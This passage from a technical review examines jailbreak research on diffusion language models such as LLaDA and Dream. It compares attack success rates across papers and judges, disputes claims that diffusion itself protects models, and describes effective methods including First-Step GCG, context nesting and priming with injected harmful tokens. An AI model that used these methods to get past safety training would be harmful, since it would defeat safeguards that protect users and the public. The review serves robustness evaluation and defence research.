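The table also contains fewer independent measurements than it seems to. Apart from the AutoDAN row, every figure matches one in *The Devil behind the mask* (Wen, Qu and colleagues, 2025) to the decimal. When He and colleagues ran PAIR and ReNeLLM on HarmBench themselves, they found a similar pattern, with PAIR at 33% on LLaDA-Instruct and 2% on Dream, and ReNeLLM at 44% and 6%.

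AutoDAN's results are much less stable. In *DiffuGuard*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested it on AdvBench requests and reported 39.2% on LLaDA-Instruct, 41.7% on LLaDA-1.5, 24.8% on MMaDA and 0% on Dream. The first three figures are far above those of Gan and colleagues, and the fourth is below. The two papers used different requests and judges, so we can't tell from them which figures better describe the models.

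On JailbreakBench, three papers ran the same two attacks on the same two models, each with a different judge. Wen and colleagues used Llama-3-70B, He and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Gan and colleagues used Llama Guard 4, a classifier for unsafe content.

| Attack and target | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on LLaDA-Instruct | 29% | 18% | 14% |
| PAIR on Dream-Instruct | 0% | 8% | 1% |
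| ReNeLLM on LLaDA-Instruct | 80% | 63% | 78% |
| ReNeLLM on Dream-Instruct | 11.5% | 11% | 74% |

The last row is worrying because Dream resists ReNeLLM well according to the first two columns but hardly at all according to the third. The judge probably accounts for much of this difference, although the papers may also have run the attack with different settings.

The response length of a diffusion model, which the operator usually fixes in advance, can determine whether the model refuses a request. Wen and colleagues show one sensitive query that LLaDA-1.5 refused when the response length was short but answered, after a few words of caution, when it was longer. An attack success rate measured at 128 tokens may therefore not hold at 512.

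### Failed attacks that did not end in refusal

A jailbreak can fail without the model refusing. Wen et al. and He et al. both scored responses with a keyword rule and a content-based judge, and the two scores often differ widely. In Wen et al.'s HarmBench tests, ReNeLLM succeeded against LLaDA-Instruct 98% of the time by keyword but 34.2% by classifier. In He et al.'s HarmBench tests, 61% of Dream's responses to PAIR contained no refusal phrase, yet the classifier counted only 2% as harmful.

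The phrase list certainly misses some refusals, but a gap of 59 points probably also includes many vague, broken or irrelevant answers. PAIR itself can contribute to the gap, since it may dilute a request so much that even a helpful answer does no harm. A weak model may also try to comply and produce nothing useful. These failures are not evidence of safety, and some of the same attacks could succeed on a more capable diffusion model.

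### The stepwise-reduction account

He et al. offer the most developed argument that diffusion itself protects a model. They started from some GCG runs on LLaDA-1.5 in which words of compliance such as "Sure" appeared in the early denoising steps, but the finished response was a refusal. *Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) independently describes responses that shift from compliance to refusal. It attributes the partial robustness of diffusion models to a mismatch between the older attacks and parallel denoising.

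He and colleagues turn the observation into a bound. They number the denoising steps downwards, so that $x_T$ is the fully masked response and $x_0$ the finished one. At each step, $x_t$ stands for the distribution over possible responses, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of safe responses. The distance to the safe region is the probability of being outside it:

$$D(x_t, \mathcal{S}) = 1 - P[x_t \in \mathcal{S}]$$

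They then assume that every denoising step shrinks this distance by some factor $\alpha_t$, which is at least 0 and less than 1:

$$D(x_{t-1}, \mathcal{S}) \le \alpha_t\, D(x_t, \mathcal{S})$$

Suppose an attack has pushed the response to a distance of at most $\delta$ when $t^*$ steps remain. Applying the assumption once for each remaining step gives

$$D(x_0, \mathcal{S}) \le \delta \prod_{t=1}^{t^*} \alpha_t$$

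If the starting distance is 0.8, the factor is 0.9 at every step, and 30 steps remain, the final distance is at most $0.8 \times 0.9^{30} \approx 0.03$. An attack that had made an unsafe response 80% likely would then have at most about a 3% chance of producing one. Bringing that bound below 1% would take 42 steps.

He et al. call this effect a "safety blessing". If it were real, an operator could make a model safer simply by running more denoising steps.

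### Does the argument hold?

The bound follows from the assumption by multiplication, so it depends on the assumption being true. He and colleagues motivate the assumption by analogy rather than deriving it. In the physics behind continuous diffusion models, denoising moves a sample towards regions of high probability, and they suppose that safety training has made those regions safe. That is in doubt when a jailbreak prompt succeeds.

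The size of the factor also matters. With 0.99 in place of 0.9, the example ends at 0.59, and the attack still usually works. Requiring each factor to be below 1 doesn't guarantee that the distance approaches zero over many steps, because the factors could themselves approach 1.

Another problem is that the bound covers only a disturbance at one moment, which later steps are free to correct. But the model processes a jailbreak prompt again at every step, so the prompt can change the factors themselves and even push them above 1. The argument for deep equilibrium models had the same problem.

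#### What the measurements capture

To check the assumption, He and colleagues used a proxy for the distance. At each step, they sampled several versions of the response and calculated the share that contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. Averaged over 100 JailbreakBench prompts, this share fell during denoising when they attacked LLaDA-1.5 with GCG, PAIR or AutoDAN-Turbo, a later method that builds up a library of attack strategies.

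The list has the usual weaknesses of a keyword rule. The larger problem is that the share would fall even if denoising did nothing for safety, because in the first steps the model's guesses for different positions often don't form phrases. A model that was certain to refuse from the start would therefore seem to begin far from the safe region and approach it as its sentences became readable.

By contrast, for a given prompt and generation method, the probability that the finished response will be unsafe may rise or fall in individual runs as the model fills in tokens, but its average over all runs stays the same from the first step to the last. More steps might still make the model safer, because changing the number of steps changes the generation method. One could test this by running PAIR with, say, 16, 32 and 64 steps and comparing the ASRs. He et al. varied the denoising settings, but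 only for an attack that already worked.

The paper's results also suggest that any reduction is small. It used the same phrase list to score finished responses, and 63% of LLaDA-1.5's responses to PAIR on JailbreakBench contained none of the phrases, so the measured distance should have ended at roughly 0.63. Even if the distance began at 1, the highest possible value, each of the 32 steps would have multiplied it by about 0.986 on average. A factor of 0.9 per step would have reduced it to about 0.03.

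#### The comparison with GPT-4o

The other support comes from a comparison across models. On HarmBench, PAIR, AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM all succeeded less often on the three diffusion models that He and colleagues tested than on GPT-4o, an autoregressive model with a reputation for strong safety training. But GPT-4o differs from these seven- or eight-billion-parameter research models in size, data, safety training and general ability, as well as in how it generates text. A more capable model also tends to give more useful answers once it complies, and the judge counts only substantively harmful answers.

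Wen and colleagues tested four diffusion models and two autoregressive ones against PAIR and a fixed jailbreak prompt called AIM, and described the two groups as comparably resistant. Neither comparison matched the models closely enough to isolate the effect of diffusion, but the second shows no sign of an advantage for diffusion models.

### When a model settles on refusal

More detailed measurements suggest that the first few denoising steps matter most for refusal. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) recorded the step at which words such as "sorry" became the top prediction for a position in LLaDA-Instruct and Dream-Instruct. This happened mostly in the first 8% of the steps.

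They then compared runs that ended in safe answers with runs that ended in unsafe ones. They counted a run as showing a refusal signal if a refusal word was ever the top prediction for any of the first 16 positions.

| LLaDA-Instruct | Unsafe answers | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Showed a refusal signal | 98% | 100% |
| Kept a refusal word | 4.1% | 98% |
| Average length of the longest signal | 7.4 steps | 21.3 steps |

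So a refusal signal appeared at some point in nearly every unsafe run, and the model then moved away from it. Dream showed the same pattern, with a signal in 96% of unsafe runs but a refusal word kept in only 2%. Denoising can therefore move a response toward or away from refusal, and He and colleagues' account covers only one of these directions.

To test whether timing matters, Wang and colleagues chose a step and forced the model to keep a refusal word if it was the top prediction at any position. In base models, which have had no safety training, doing this in the earliest steps reduced the ASR, but the benefit faded after step 8. Li and colleagues likewise found that inserting "Sorry" during a 64-step run of LLaDA-Instruct helped more the earlier they did it.

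This fits the standard masked design, in which kept tokens are permanent, but it fits poorly with the stepwise-reduction account, in which early disturbances should be the least harmful because the model has the most steps left to correct them. In practice, early tokens are the hardest to overcome, and this is equally true of compliant words that an attacker has placed in the response. The "Sure" that disappears in a run on LLaDA must have been a provisional guess that the model never kept.

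The rule for choosing which tokens to keep has some effect too. When Li and colleagues made LLaDA keep random predictions instead of its most confident ones, AutoDAN's success rate fell from 39.2% to 29.6%. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems also fell, from 74.7% to 63.9%, so the attack may have failed more often partly because the model had become less capable.

Wang and colleagues tried a more targeted change, in which the model keeps a refusal word once it has been a strong candidate for three steps in a row. On plain HarmBench requests, this lowered LLaDA's ASR from 28.75% to 23.25% and Dream's from 10% to 5.25%, with almost no loss of accuracy on other tasks. Most of LLaDA's unsafe answers remained, which suggests that losing a refusal during generation explains only some of them.

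A rival account puts the decision earlier still. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, looked at the model's predictions while the response was still fully masked. They added up the probability of refusal words over all positions and divided it by the probability of words that signal compliance:

$$R_0 = \frac{\sum_i P_{\text{refuse},i}}{\sum_i P_{\text{comply},i}}$$

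The ratio was 5 to 11 times higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. When one request of each kind was compared, the harmful one had the higher ratio 86% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. The tendency to refuse can therefore be partly detected before the model writes anything.

Bach and colleagues picture safe and harmful responses as two valleys with a barrier between them. Safety training makes the response to a harmful request start in the safe valley. A jailbreak has to either disguise the request so that the response starts outside that valley, or force the response over the barrier during denoising. On this view, the later steps mostly continue a tendency present from the start.

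This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it has gaps. A ratio that separates harmful requests from harmless ones may not predict which harmful requests the model will refuse. In addition, Bach and colleagues tested attacks designed for diffusion models, not PAIR, AutoDAN or ReNeLLM. Measuring $R_0$ for prompts from those three attacks would be an easy way to find out whether the successful prompts work by disguising the harmful request.

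### Requests inside a larger task

ReNeLLM is the clearest example of an older jailbreak that works on diffusion models. It rewords the request and places it inside a larger benign task, a step He et al. call context nesting. To separate the effects of the two steps, they also tested rewording alone. On JailbreakBench, the full attack succeeded 63% of the time on LLaDA-Instruct and 64% on LLaDA-1.5. Rewording alone succeeded 9% and 10% of the time, no better than plain requests, which succeeded 15% and 10% of the time.

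Nesting alone did better than the full attack. It needs no second language model and no repeated queries, which makes it cheap as well.

| ASR of context nesting alone | LLaDA-Instruct | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 86% | 87% | 33% |
| HarmBench | 78% | 79% | 14% |

Dream was again the most resistant, though the success rate rose from 0% with plain requests to 33%. On the LLaDA models, success stayed high when He and colleagues varied the response length from 128 to 512 tokens.

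He and colleagues use their own account to explain the exception. They find that under nesting the product of the reduction factors stays close to 1, so denoising doesn't suppress the harmful content. But they estimate each factor as the ratio of one step's distance to the previous step's, so when the factors are multiplied, the intermediate distances cancel and the product is just the last distance divided by the first. A product near 1 therefore means only that refusal phrases were about as rare at the end as at the beginning, which restates the fact that the model didn't refuse without explaining why.

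The measurements aren't consistent across models either. Under ReNeLLM, the distance stayed high on LLaDA-1.5, as the explanation requires, but according to the paper's appendix it fell on LLaDA-Instruct, where the attack was almost as successful. A simpler explanation is that the model treats the request as part of a task to complete and is less likely to recognise it as something to refuse. This effect would not be specific to diffusion models, since ReNeLLM was developed for autoregressive models and worked even better on GPT-4o.

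Nesting also worked on Google's Gemini Diffusion, where He and colleagues obtained unsafe output for 5 of 10 JailbreakBench prompts. They had to enter the prompts by hand because the model had no public API. With so few prompts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. They report no results for plain requests on this model, so the test shows that Gemini Diffusion can be jailbroken through prompting alone, but not how much the nesting contributed.

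Gan and colleagues found that harmful responses obtained from autoregressive models transfer to diffusion models much better than the jailbreak prompts do. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) reports that diffusion models can also generate prompts that jailbreak other language models, including proprietary ones.

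## Is the resistance of diffusion language models to gradient-based attacks real?

Much of this resistance is not real. On LLaDA-1.5, a version of GCG that estimates the likelihood of a harmful response by random sampling succeeded on 12.5% of JailbreakBench requests. Changing only the quantity that the attack optimises raised its success rate to 49.5%. The low success rates that several papers report for GCG on diffusion models therefore partly reflect how poorly the attack suited those models. Some black-box attacks succeed on even more than 49.5% of requests.

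### One response, many paths

GCG's loss is exact for an autoregressive model, which can write the target text in only one order. A diffusion model can write it in many. Suppose it keeps one token per step and picks the position at random. If $\pi$ is the network's prediction for a masked position, the probability of a two-token response $r$ to a request $q$ is an average over two paths:

$$p(r \mid q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\pi(r^1 \mid q)\,\pi(r^2 \mid q, r^1) + \pi(r^2 \mid q)\,\pi(r^1 \mid q, r^2)\right]$$

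Three tokens can be generated one at a time in six different orders, and twenty tokens in about $2.4\times10^{18}$. Summing over that many paths is infeasible, let alone differentiating the sum. The usual rule of keeping the most confident predictions makes the problem harder, because the order then depends on the predictions themselves.

Researchers have tried several ways round this, and they label all of them GCG in their results tables. Li and colleagues knew of no successful direct use of GCG on diffusion models, so they optimised their suffixes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an autoregressive model, and then applied them to diffusion models. This transfer attack does not use the diffusion model's gradients. He and colleagues forced LLaDA-1.5 to write strictly from left to right, which leaves a single path but is not how people normally run the model. The remaining options are to estimate the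 likelihood from a sample of random maskings, or to replace it with a quantity that can be computed in one pass through the network.

### Choosing candidates by a noisy loss

In *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, Neyroud and Corley (2026) computed the loss by sampling random maskings of the target and averaging the bound that LLaDA's developers use for likelihoods. Their final experiments used LLaDA-Base, which has no instruction training, and 50 AdvBench requests that had not produced harmful output when left unaltered.

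The loss fluctuated from round to round and ranked the candidates badly. In one set of ten altered prompts, the losses ranged from 24.63 to 117.47. Only one of the ten produced a harmful answer, and its loss of 31.26 was the third worst, so an attacker who selected prompts by loss would have discarded it.

Sampling error can mislead the attack even when the average loss is a sensible target. Suppose the 32 candidates in a round are equally good, and each loss estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. GCG selects the lowest estimate, which will be about 2 below the true loss. The attacker then records a false improvement, which disappears when the next round re-estimates the loss. Scoring all the candidates on the same maskings would reduce the problem.

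Sampling noise may not have been the main problem, though. LLaDA's developers recommend 128 maskings per estimate, and Neyroud and Corley found that the loss was no more volatile with fewer. If random masking had caused most of the volatility, using fewer maskings should have increased it. The loss may have been a poor predictor of whether the model would comply, in which case more samples wouldn't have helped.

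The researchers compared three attacks. Two optimised a 20-token suffix, one starting from random tokens and the other from a suffix found on the autoregressive model Qwen 2.5. The third replaced words in the request itself. Both suffix attacks mostly failed and often led to repetitive or meaningless output, while editing the request worked much better. But for the third attack, the researchers also tested every candidate on the model and stopped as soon as one worked. With 5 rounds of 25 candidates, the attack had up to 125 chances to find a working prompt, regardless of its loss. In 11% of cases, it found a working prompt that was not the one selected by loss. Editing the request can also change what it asks for.

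The suffix attacks were small by the usual standards. They ran 60 rounds of 32 candidates, or 1,920 in total, which is less than 1% of the 256,000 in a full GCG run on an autoregressive model. Scoring each candidate with 128 maskings would take about 246,000 passes through the network, nearly as many as the full GCG run needs. Neyroud and Corley name computing power as their main limitation.

Using a base model also makes the failed attacks harder to interpret. They counted every harmless output as a refusal, including nonsense, and by that standard LLaDA-Base "refused" 93.65% of AdvBench. Attacks on the instruction-trained model also overwhelmingly failed in their trials, but they dropped that model from the final experiments because attacking it took too much computation. The experiment shows that a low-compute version of GCG with a sampled loss works poorly on LLaDA, but it can't show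 that LLaDA resists gradient attacks.

### Large gradients that point in different directions

*Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) makes the most explicit claim that the resistance comes from the architecture, though the paper is mainly about typing errors and overconfidence. It paired LLaDA with Llama-3-8B and Dream with Qwen2.5-7B, and attacked all four models with suffixes of 4 and 8 tokens over 50 optimisation steps. The attacks aimed to make the models answer TriviaQA questions wrongly, so the experiment doesn't test refusal.

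| Model | Type | Largest drop in accuracy | Average gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | diffusion | −0.02 (a slight gain) | 2,100 |
| Llama-3-8B | autoregressive | 0.44 | 427 |
| Dream-7B | diffusion | 0.05 | 1,472 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | autoregressive | 0.25 | 1,627 |

Both autoregressive models reached the threshold of a 20% drop, but neither diffusion model did. The diffusion models' gradients were large, so they had not vanished. But during the attacks, the loss swung up and down on the diffusion models, while it rose steadily on the autoregressive models. Yadav and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models' gradients are incoherent, meaning they point in very different directions depending on which tokens are masked. They call the resistance a by-product of training on random maskings.

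The description of the gradients is plausible, but the noise comes from the attack. Yadav and colleagues computed each gradient from a single random masking, while the loss they wanted to raise is an average over all maskings. For a given suffix, that average and its gradient are fixed. The loss landscape appears jagged to the attacker because each step uses a different random masking. This is a stochastic obfuscated gradient, and the known remedy is to average over many maskings.

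One could measure the coherence directly. Take $k$ gradients $g_1,\dots,g_k$ for the same suffix under different maskings, and compare the length of their average with their average length:

$$C_k = \frac{\left\lVert \frac{1}{k}\sum_j g_j \right\rVert}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_j \lVert g_j \rVert}$$

The ratio is 1 if all the gradients agree and about $1/\sqrt{k}$ if their directions are unrelated, which is 0.125 for 64 maskings. A value clearly above $1/\sqrt{k}$ would mean averaging recovers a usable direction. Yadav and colleagues infer incoherence from the shape of the loss curves, which is weaker evidence. Their loss is a sum over the masked tokens, so it is larger when the random masking hides more of them. If the curves plot this single-masking loss, they would fluctuate even if the suffix never changed.

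Short answers make this worse. The attack draws a masking rate $t$ evenly between 0 and 1 and masks each answer token with that probability. The chance of masking none of $L$ tokens is

$$\int_0^1 (1-t)^L\,dt = \frac{1}{L+1}$$

For a three-token answer, a quarter of the steps would have no masked token to predict and hence a gradient of zero.

Another problem is that the attack raises an upper bound on $-\log p$ for the correct answer, which doesn't guarantee that $-\log p$ itself rises. Even a perfect optimiser might therefore leave the model's answers unchanged. A jailbreak doesn't have this problem because it lowers the bound for a harmful response, and a low enough bound guarantees that the response is likely.

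The diffusion models may also have had little accuracy to lose. On a larger set of 200 TriviaQA questions, LLaDA answered 18.5% correctly without any attack and Dream 22%, against 54.5% for Llama-3 and 40% for Qwen2.5. An absolute drop of 20 points would hardly have been possible for LLaDA and would have left Dream with almost every answer wrong. The paper doesn't specify whether the drops are absolute or relative. The sample size for the second pair is also unclear, because the paper gives it as 50 questions, but neither 0.05 nor 0.25 of 50 is a whole number.

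Suffixes optimised on the diffusion models lowered the accuracy of autoregressive models by 0.12 to 0.15, which is hard to explain if the optimisation failed. Either the search did find something harmful, or any string of odd tokens does that much damage to those models. Testing random suffixes of the same length would show which explanation is right.

In their results section, Yadav and colleagues claim only resistance to short gradient-based suffixes under a small search budget, which fits the data, and they note that longer suffixes and larger budgets remain untested. But in their conclusion, they list natural resistance to gradient attacks as a universal trait of the architecture, which the experiment can't support.

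### Attacking the first step

Yamabe and Sakuma (2026), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, found a way to avoid the sampling. At the first denoising step the whole response is masked, so there is only one possible starting state. The network predicts every position at once, and the attacker can read off the probability it gives to each token of the target. Their attack, First-Step GCG, searches for the suffix that maximises

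$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{first}}(s) = \log \pi_\theta(\tilde r_1 = r \mid q\oplus s,\, r_0) = \sum_{i}\log \pi_\theta(r^i \mid q\oplus s,\, r_0)$$

where $q\oplus s$ is the request followed by the suffix, $r_0$ the fully masked response, $\tilde r_1$ the first full prediction, and $r$ the harmful target. One pass gives the exact value, and the gradient is exact too.

#### Does a likely first step make the response likely?

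The attacker really wants the *finished* response to be harmful, and the first prediction is mostly discarded. Yamabe and Sakuma connect the two with a theorem. They assume monotonicity, which means that the target is at least as likely at every later step $t$, when the model has already kept some of its tokens, as it was at the first:

$$\log \pi_\theta(\tilde r_{t+1}=r \mid q, r_t) \;\ge\; \log \pi_\theta(\tilde r_1 = r \mid q, r_0)$$

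From this they derive, for a run of $T$ steps,

$$\log p(r_T = r \mid q, r_0) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{T}\log \pi_\theta(\tilde r_1 = r\mid q, r_0)$$

The factor $1/T$ can't be right. A response of two independent tokens, each with probability $p$, is a counterexample. Monotonicity holds, and the true log-likelihood and the first-step log-likelihood are both $2\log p$. The theorem therefore implies that $2\log p \ge \frac{2}{T}\log p$, which is false for any $T$ of 2 or more because $\log p$ is negative. With $p = 0.5$ and two steps, the theorem gives a lower bound of 50% on the probability, but the true value is 25%. The error starts at the first inequality of the proof, which fails on this example.

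A sound version is easy to get from a slightly stronger assumption. Suppose that each *individual* target token is at least as likely once the model has kept other target tokens as it was when everything was masked. Every path to the response is a product of such probabilities, so every path is at least as likely as the product of the first-step probabilities. An average over paths can't be smaller than its smallest member. Therefore

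$$\log p(r_T = r \mid q, r_0) \;\ge\; \log \pi_\theta(\tilde r_1 = r\mid q, r_0)$$

with no factor in front. In the two-token example the two sides are equal. The correction makes no difference to the attack, because the suffix that maximises a quantity also maximises any fixed fraction of it.

The left-hand side of the published assumption adds up only the tokens still masked at that step, so the assumption can hold just because there are fewer terms, even if some tokens have become less likely. To check it, Yamabe and Sakuma filled in the first part of harmful targets from JailbreakBench and measured how much more likely the remaining tokens became. The average gain per token was positive on all three models they tested, and it grew as they filled in more. This supports the assumption but doesn't establish it for every token. The test also used a continuous opening, whereas real runs with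 random masking leave scattered tokens in place. The argument also assumes that the model chooses at random which tokens to keep, so it doesn't directly cover the common rule of keeping the most confident ones.

Even when the bound holds, it can be very loose. If a model produces one of two ten-token phrases with equal probability, and the phrases differ in every position, the first phrase has a 50% chance. But each of its tokens has probability 0.5 at the first step, so the product is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. Yamabe and Sakuma argue that the attack works anyway because a compliant token kept early on steers the remaining steps, so shifting the early predictions may be enough. This agrees with the finding that refusals and compliant words have the most influence in the first few steps.

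#### The results

They ran both kinds of GCG on JailbreakBench, with 20-token suffixes, 500 rounds and 64 candidates per round. The sampled version averaged over 64 maskings. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as a success.

| | LLaDA-Instruct | LLaDA-1.5 | MMaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, plain request | 2.0% | 1.0% | 79.7% |
| ASR, sampled GCG | 20.0% | 12.5% | 85.3% |
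| ASR, First-Step GCG | 58.0% | 49.5% | 92.7% |
| Hours per prompt, sampled | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Hours per prompt, first-step | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

On the two LLaDA models, the ASR roughly tripled or quadrupled in about a twentieth of the time. MMaDA complied with most plain requests, so it had little resistance to break. The comparison is fair because the model, requests, judge, suffix length and number of rounds were the same, and it shows that computing power wasn't what limited the sampled attack. Averaging over 64 maskings, which gives a rough estimate of the right objective, did help the attacker, since 20% is well above 2%. But it helped far less than precisely computing an easier objective.

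The attack success rate doesn't depend much on how the judge treats vague answers. On LLaDA-1.5, a keyword rule gave a rate of 51.5%, close to GPT-4o's 49.5%, so GPT-4o classified nearly all the responses without a refusal phrase as harmful. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, was stricter and gave 36%.

### Targets further into the response

In principle, an attacker can target any position in a diffusion model's response. *Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) adapted GCG to LLaDA-Instruct and ran it on 100 AdvBench requests with two kinds of target. The attack succeeded 33% of the time when the target was an affirmative phrase at the very beginning of the response, but 2% of the time when it was a phrase at the thirtieth token, such as one introducing the next step of a procedure. With the later target, the loss stayed high throughout.

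Xie and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the model generates tokens. Over 32 steps of a 128-token response, the average position of newly kept tokens moved almost steadily from left to right, for harmful and harmless requests alike. A suffix meant to produce a fixed phrase in the middle of the response works against this order. They conclude that attackers have little control over the middle of a response, and they treat GCG as the upper limit of what an attacker could do there.

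The second conclusion is too strong, since First-Step GCG later reached 58% on the same model, though with different requests and a different judge. The first may be true but not specific to diffusion. An autoregressive model would also be unlikely to put an exact phrase at the thirtieth token, because it would first have to write 29 tokens that lead up to it. Xie and colleagues didn't run that comparison. An attacker who wants a harmful answer also doesn't need an exact phrase at an exact position.

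### Four success rates for the same model

Four published success rates for GCG on LLaDA-1.5 with JailbreakBench requests range from 12.5% to 49.5%. Yamabe and Sakuma reported both the lowest and the highest. The 16% figure comes from He et al., who took it as a first sign that denoising protects a model. The 21% figure comes from Gan et al., who describe their GCG as a transferred attack and don't give its settings.

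JailbreakBench has 100 requests, so each figure has some sampling error. The last column gives 95% Wilson confidence intervals.

| How the attacker found the suffix | Judge | Plain requests | With GCG | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood sampled over random maskings | GPT-4o, score of 3 or more | 1% | 12.5% | 7% to 20% |
| Model forced to write left to right | GPT-4o, score of 5 | 10% | 16% | 10% to 24% |
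| Transferred suffix | Llama Guard 4 | 5% | 21% | 14% to 30% |
| Likelihood at the first step | GPT-4o, score of 3 or more | 1% | 49.5% | 40% to 59% |

The first three figures are all consistent with a true rate of 17%, so their order means nothing. The fourth is clearly different. The two attacks by Yamabe and Sakuma differ only in their objective, and their rates are 37 points apart, with a margin of about 12 points either way.

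The three papers' set-ups differ in more than the attack. Yamabe and Sakuma ran 128 denoising steps for 128 tokens, while He and colleagues generally ran 32, so the model kept about four tokens at a time. Plain requests succeeded ten times as often in the second set-up, even though a response needed a higher score from the judge to count as a success. Something about the generation settings or the judging must have made that version of the model more compliant to begin with. GCG had little effect there, raising the success rate from 10% to 16%, a gain of six requests in a hundred that could easily be chance.

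Part of the gap between 21% and 49.5% comes from the choice of judge. With Llama Guard 3 as the judge instead of GPT-4o, First-Step GCG scored 36%, and the interval around that figure (27% to 46%) overlaps with the interval around 21%.

Gan and colleagues' other results also suggest that the attack was poorly fitted to the models. On HarmBench, GCG raised the ASR from 17.7% to 24.3% on LLaDA-Instruct and from 0% to 6.7% on Dream. But on MMaDA with JailbreakBench requests, it lowered the ASR from 57% without a suffix to 32%, probably because the suffixes just disrupted the model's responses.

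He and colleagues compared their 16% with a rate of about 50% for GCG on Llama-3-8B, which they took from another paper. First-Step GCG also reaches about 50% on LLaDA-1.5. These two figures come from different experiments, so they don't prove that the models are equally robust. But the original gap, which suggested an advantage for diffusion, came from comparing an attack suited to Llama-3-8B with one that was not suited to the diffusion model.

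### How much was the weakness of the attack?

On LLaDA-1.5, the sampled attack failed on 87.5% of requests, and the better objective lowered that failure rate by 37 percentage points. So at least two-fifths of the model's apparent resistance to GCG was due to a weak attack. On LLaDA-Instruct, the better objective lowered the failure rate by 38 points from 80%, so the share was nearly half.

These are minimum figures, and other results from Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that the true share is larger. With the same judge and requests, the black-box attack ReNeLLM succeeded on LLaDA-1.5 96.7% of the time. Crescendo, which builds up to the harmful request over several turns, reached 81.7%. When a black-box attack beats a white-box one, it is a classic sign that the gradient attack is failing to find inputs that would work. This evidence is less conclusive here than for images, because ReNeLLM can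 rewrite the whole request, while GCG can only add 20 tokens to it. Still, ReNeLLM succeeded on most of the requests where First-Step GCG failed. Even under Llama Guard 3, ReNeLLM scored 74.3%, compared with 36% for First-Step GCG.

The search could also be larger. Its 500 rounds of 64 candidates total 32,000, an eighth of a standard GCG run. Each prompt takes only about 12 minutes, so a full-sized search seems feasible. An attacker could also shortlist candidates by their first-step loss and then run the model to completion on the best few, which would avoid relying on the bound.

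A weak attack can also hide real differences between models. After Yamabe and Sakuma retrained LLaDA-1.5 to recover from harmful tokens, First-Step GCG succeeded on 15% of requests. The weaker sampled attack succeeded on 12.5% of requests against the original model, so someone who tested the original with only that attack would have thought it as safe as the retrained one.

It is still unclear whether any of the remaining resistance comes from diffusion. Dream resisted transferred GCG best, with a 3% attack success rate on JailbreakBench, but Yamabe and Sakuma did not test it. Dream also resists most black-box prompts that work on LLaDA, another diffusion model, so its training is a more likely cause than diffusion. A direct test would run First-Step GCG on Dream and ordinary GCG on the autoregressive model it was initialized from, with the same requests, judge and number of candidates. Models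 that can revise their tokens, such as DiffusionGemma, would need a different attack objective, because they may later replace an early compliant token.

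## What weaknesses does filling in masked text create, and can training remove them?

If an attacker writes part of a harmful answer into a diffusion model's response, most safety-trained models will fill in the rest. Developers usually train these models to refuse when the whole response is masked, so the models don't learn to recover from harmful text already in it. Training on partly harmful responses greatly reduces this weakness. In the best published result on LLaDA-Instruct, it lowered the success rate of one such attack from 82.9% to 1.3%. But a different attack later succeeded more often on a model trained this way than on one that wasn't.

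### Refusals learned from a blank response

Let $q$ be a harmful request, $r$ a harmful response, $r_0$ the fully masked response, and $r_t$ a response in which some tokens of $r$ are already in place. Safety training lowers the probability of $r$ when generation starts from $r_0$. An attacker who controls part of the response starts from $r_t$ instead, and usually

$$p(r \mid q, r_t) > p(r \mid q, r_0)$$

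Lowering the right-hand side does not necessarily lower the left-hand side. Yamabe and Sakuma call this the priming vulnerability. Autoregressive models have a similar weakness, but only at the start of the answer.

The experiment to measure this effect used the 100 JailbreakBench requests and a harmful response to each, generated by a model without safety training. At a chosen denoising step, the target model's predictions were replaced with this response. The usual rule then kept a random share of the tokens and masked the rest, and the target model finished the response by itself. With 128 tokens and 128 steps, intervening at step 1 leaves one token of the harmful response in place, and intervening at step 16 leaves about 16.

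That single token raised the attack success rate (ASR) on LLaDA-Instruct from 2% to 21%. Intervening at step 16 raised it above 80% on all three models tested. In the main results, averaged over three runs, the ASR was 17.3% for step 1, 44.0% for step 4, 88.7% for step 16 and 96.7% for step 32. The difference between 17.3% and 21% is within the variation between runs.

When the attacker intervenes late, some successes may reflect content that the attacker already had. By step 32, the attacker has supplied a quarter of the answer, and the judge reads the whole answer. At step 1, the attacker has supplied only one token, which is too little to explain a success, so that result is the clearest evidence of a weakness in the model.

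Even a harmless injected token can make a refusal less likely. In a test with one harmful request, Yamabe and Sakuma placed various words in the middle of a blank response and measured the total probability of refusal phrases. Words that imply a continuing answer lowered it most, and some unrelated nouns lowered it too. Words about the harmful topic had no consistent effect, probably because refusals often name the topic. A filter that looks for dangerous words in the supplied text would therefore miss many of the tokens that reduce refusals.

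Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, measured how quickly the effect of safety training fades as a harmful response is filled in. They took 150 harmful requests with harmful responses and revealed each response one token at a time. At every step they measured the difference between the next predictions of a safety-trained LLaDA model and its base model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence started high and fell rapidly, whether they revealed the tokens from left to right, at random or in order of confidence. Some decline is natural, since a nearly complete text leaves few plausible tokens for any model to predict. But the divergence stayed large in a model that they had trained against this weakness, so the rapid decline isn't inevitable.

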